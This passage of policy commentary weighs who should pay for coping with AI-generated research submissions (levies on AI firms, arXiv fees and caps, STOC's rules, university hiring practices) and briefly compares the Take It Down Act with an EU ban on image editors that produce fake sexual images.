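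Bernardi and colleagues want governments, philanthropists and private organisations to fund adaptation, but don't say how to split the cost. Governments could charge AI companies a small levy based on how much people use their models. The levy would fall on the firms that profit, and the money could pay for moderators or fraud investigators. But it would also tax the great majority of uses, which do no harm, and it would miss people who run models on their own computers. Companies could also give arXiv free tools that help moderators find weak papers, or release new abilities in stages, which Bernardi and colleagues recommend because it gives other people time to prepare.

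arXiv could charge authors instead. A fee of $20 would have raised about $800,000 in September. A well-funded laboratory would not notice it and might go on sending as many papers as before, while a student in a poor country might stop sending any. A cap treats them more equally, at least on paper. In practice it is hardest on people who work alone, because a member of a large group can ask a colleague to submit. Rejected papers count towards the limit too, as Avasthi notes, so a newcomer who misjudges the rules twice has to wait until the next month.

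STOC's rules may have similar side effects. Publishing names gives authors a reason not to submit work they would be ashamed of, but it also lets reviewers see who comes from an unknown university. Recording an explanation video is easier for a confident English speaker than for a mathematician who learned English from textbooks. The conference could reduce this problem by accepting subtitles or explanations in other languages, which AI translation now makes practical.

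Universities could relieve much of the pressure on preprint servers and conferences at little cost. Researchers submit so many papers partly because employers count them. If hiring committees closely read three of each candidate's papers instead, researchers would lose most of their reason to write thirty. Preprint servers and conferences can't make that change themselves.

Under the Take It Down Act, a victim of fake sexual images has to find them, report them to each website and check that they are gone, perhaps for years. The EU ban puts more of the work on the company that offers the image editor, which can block such images before anyone has to look for them.
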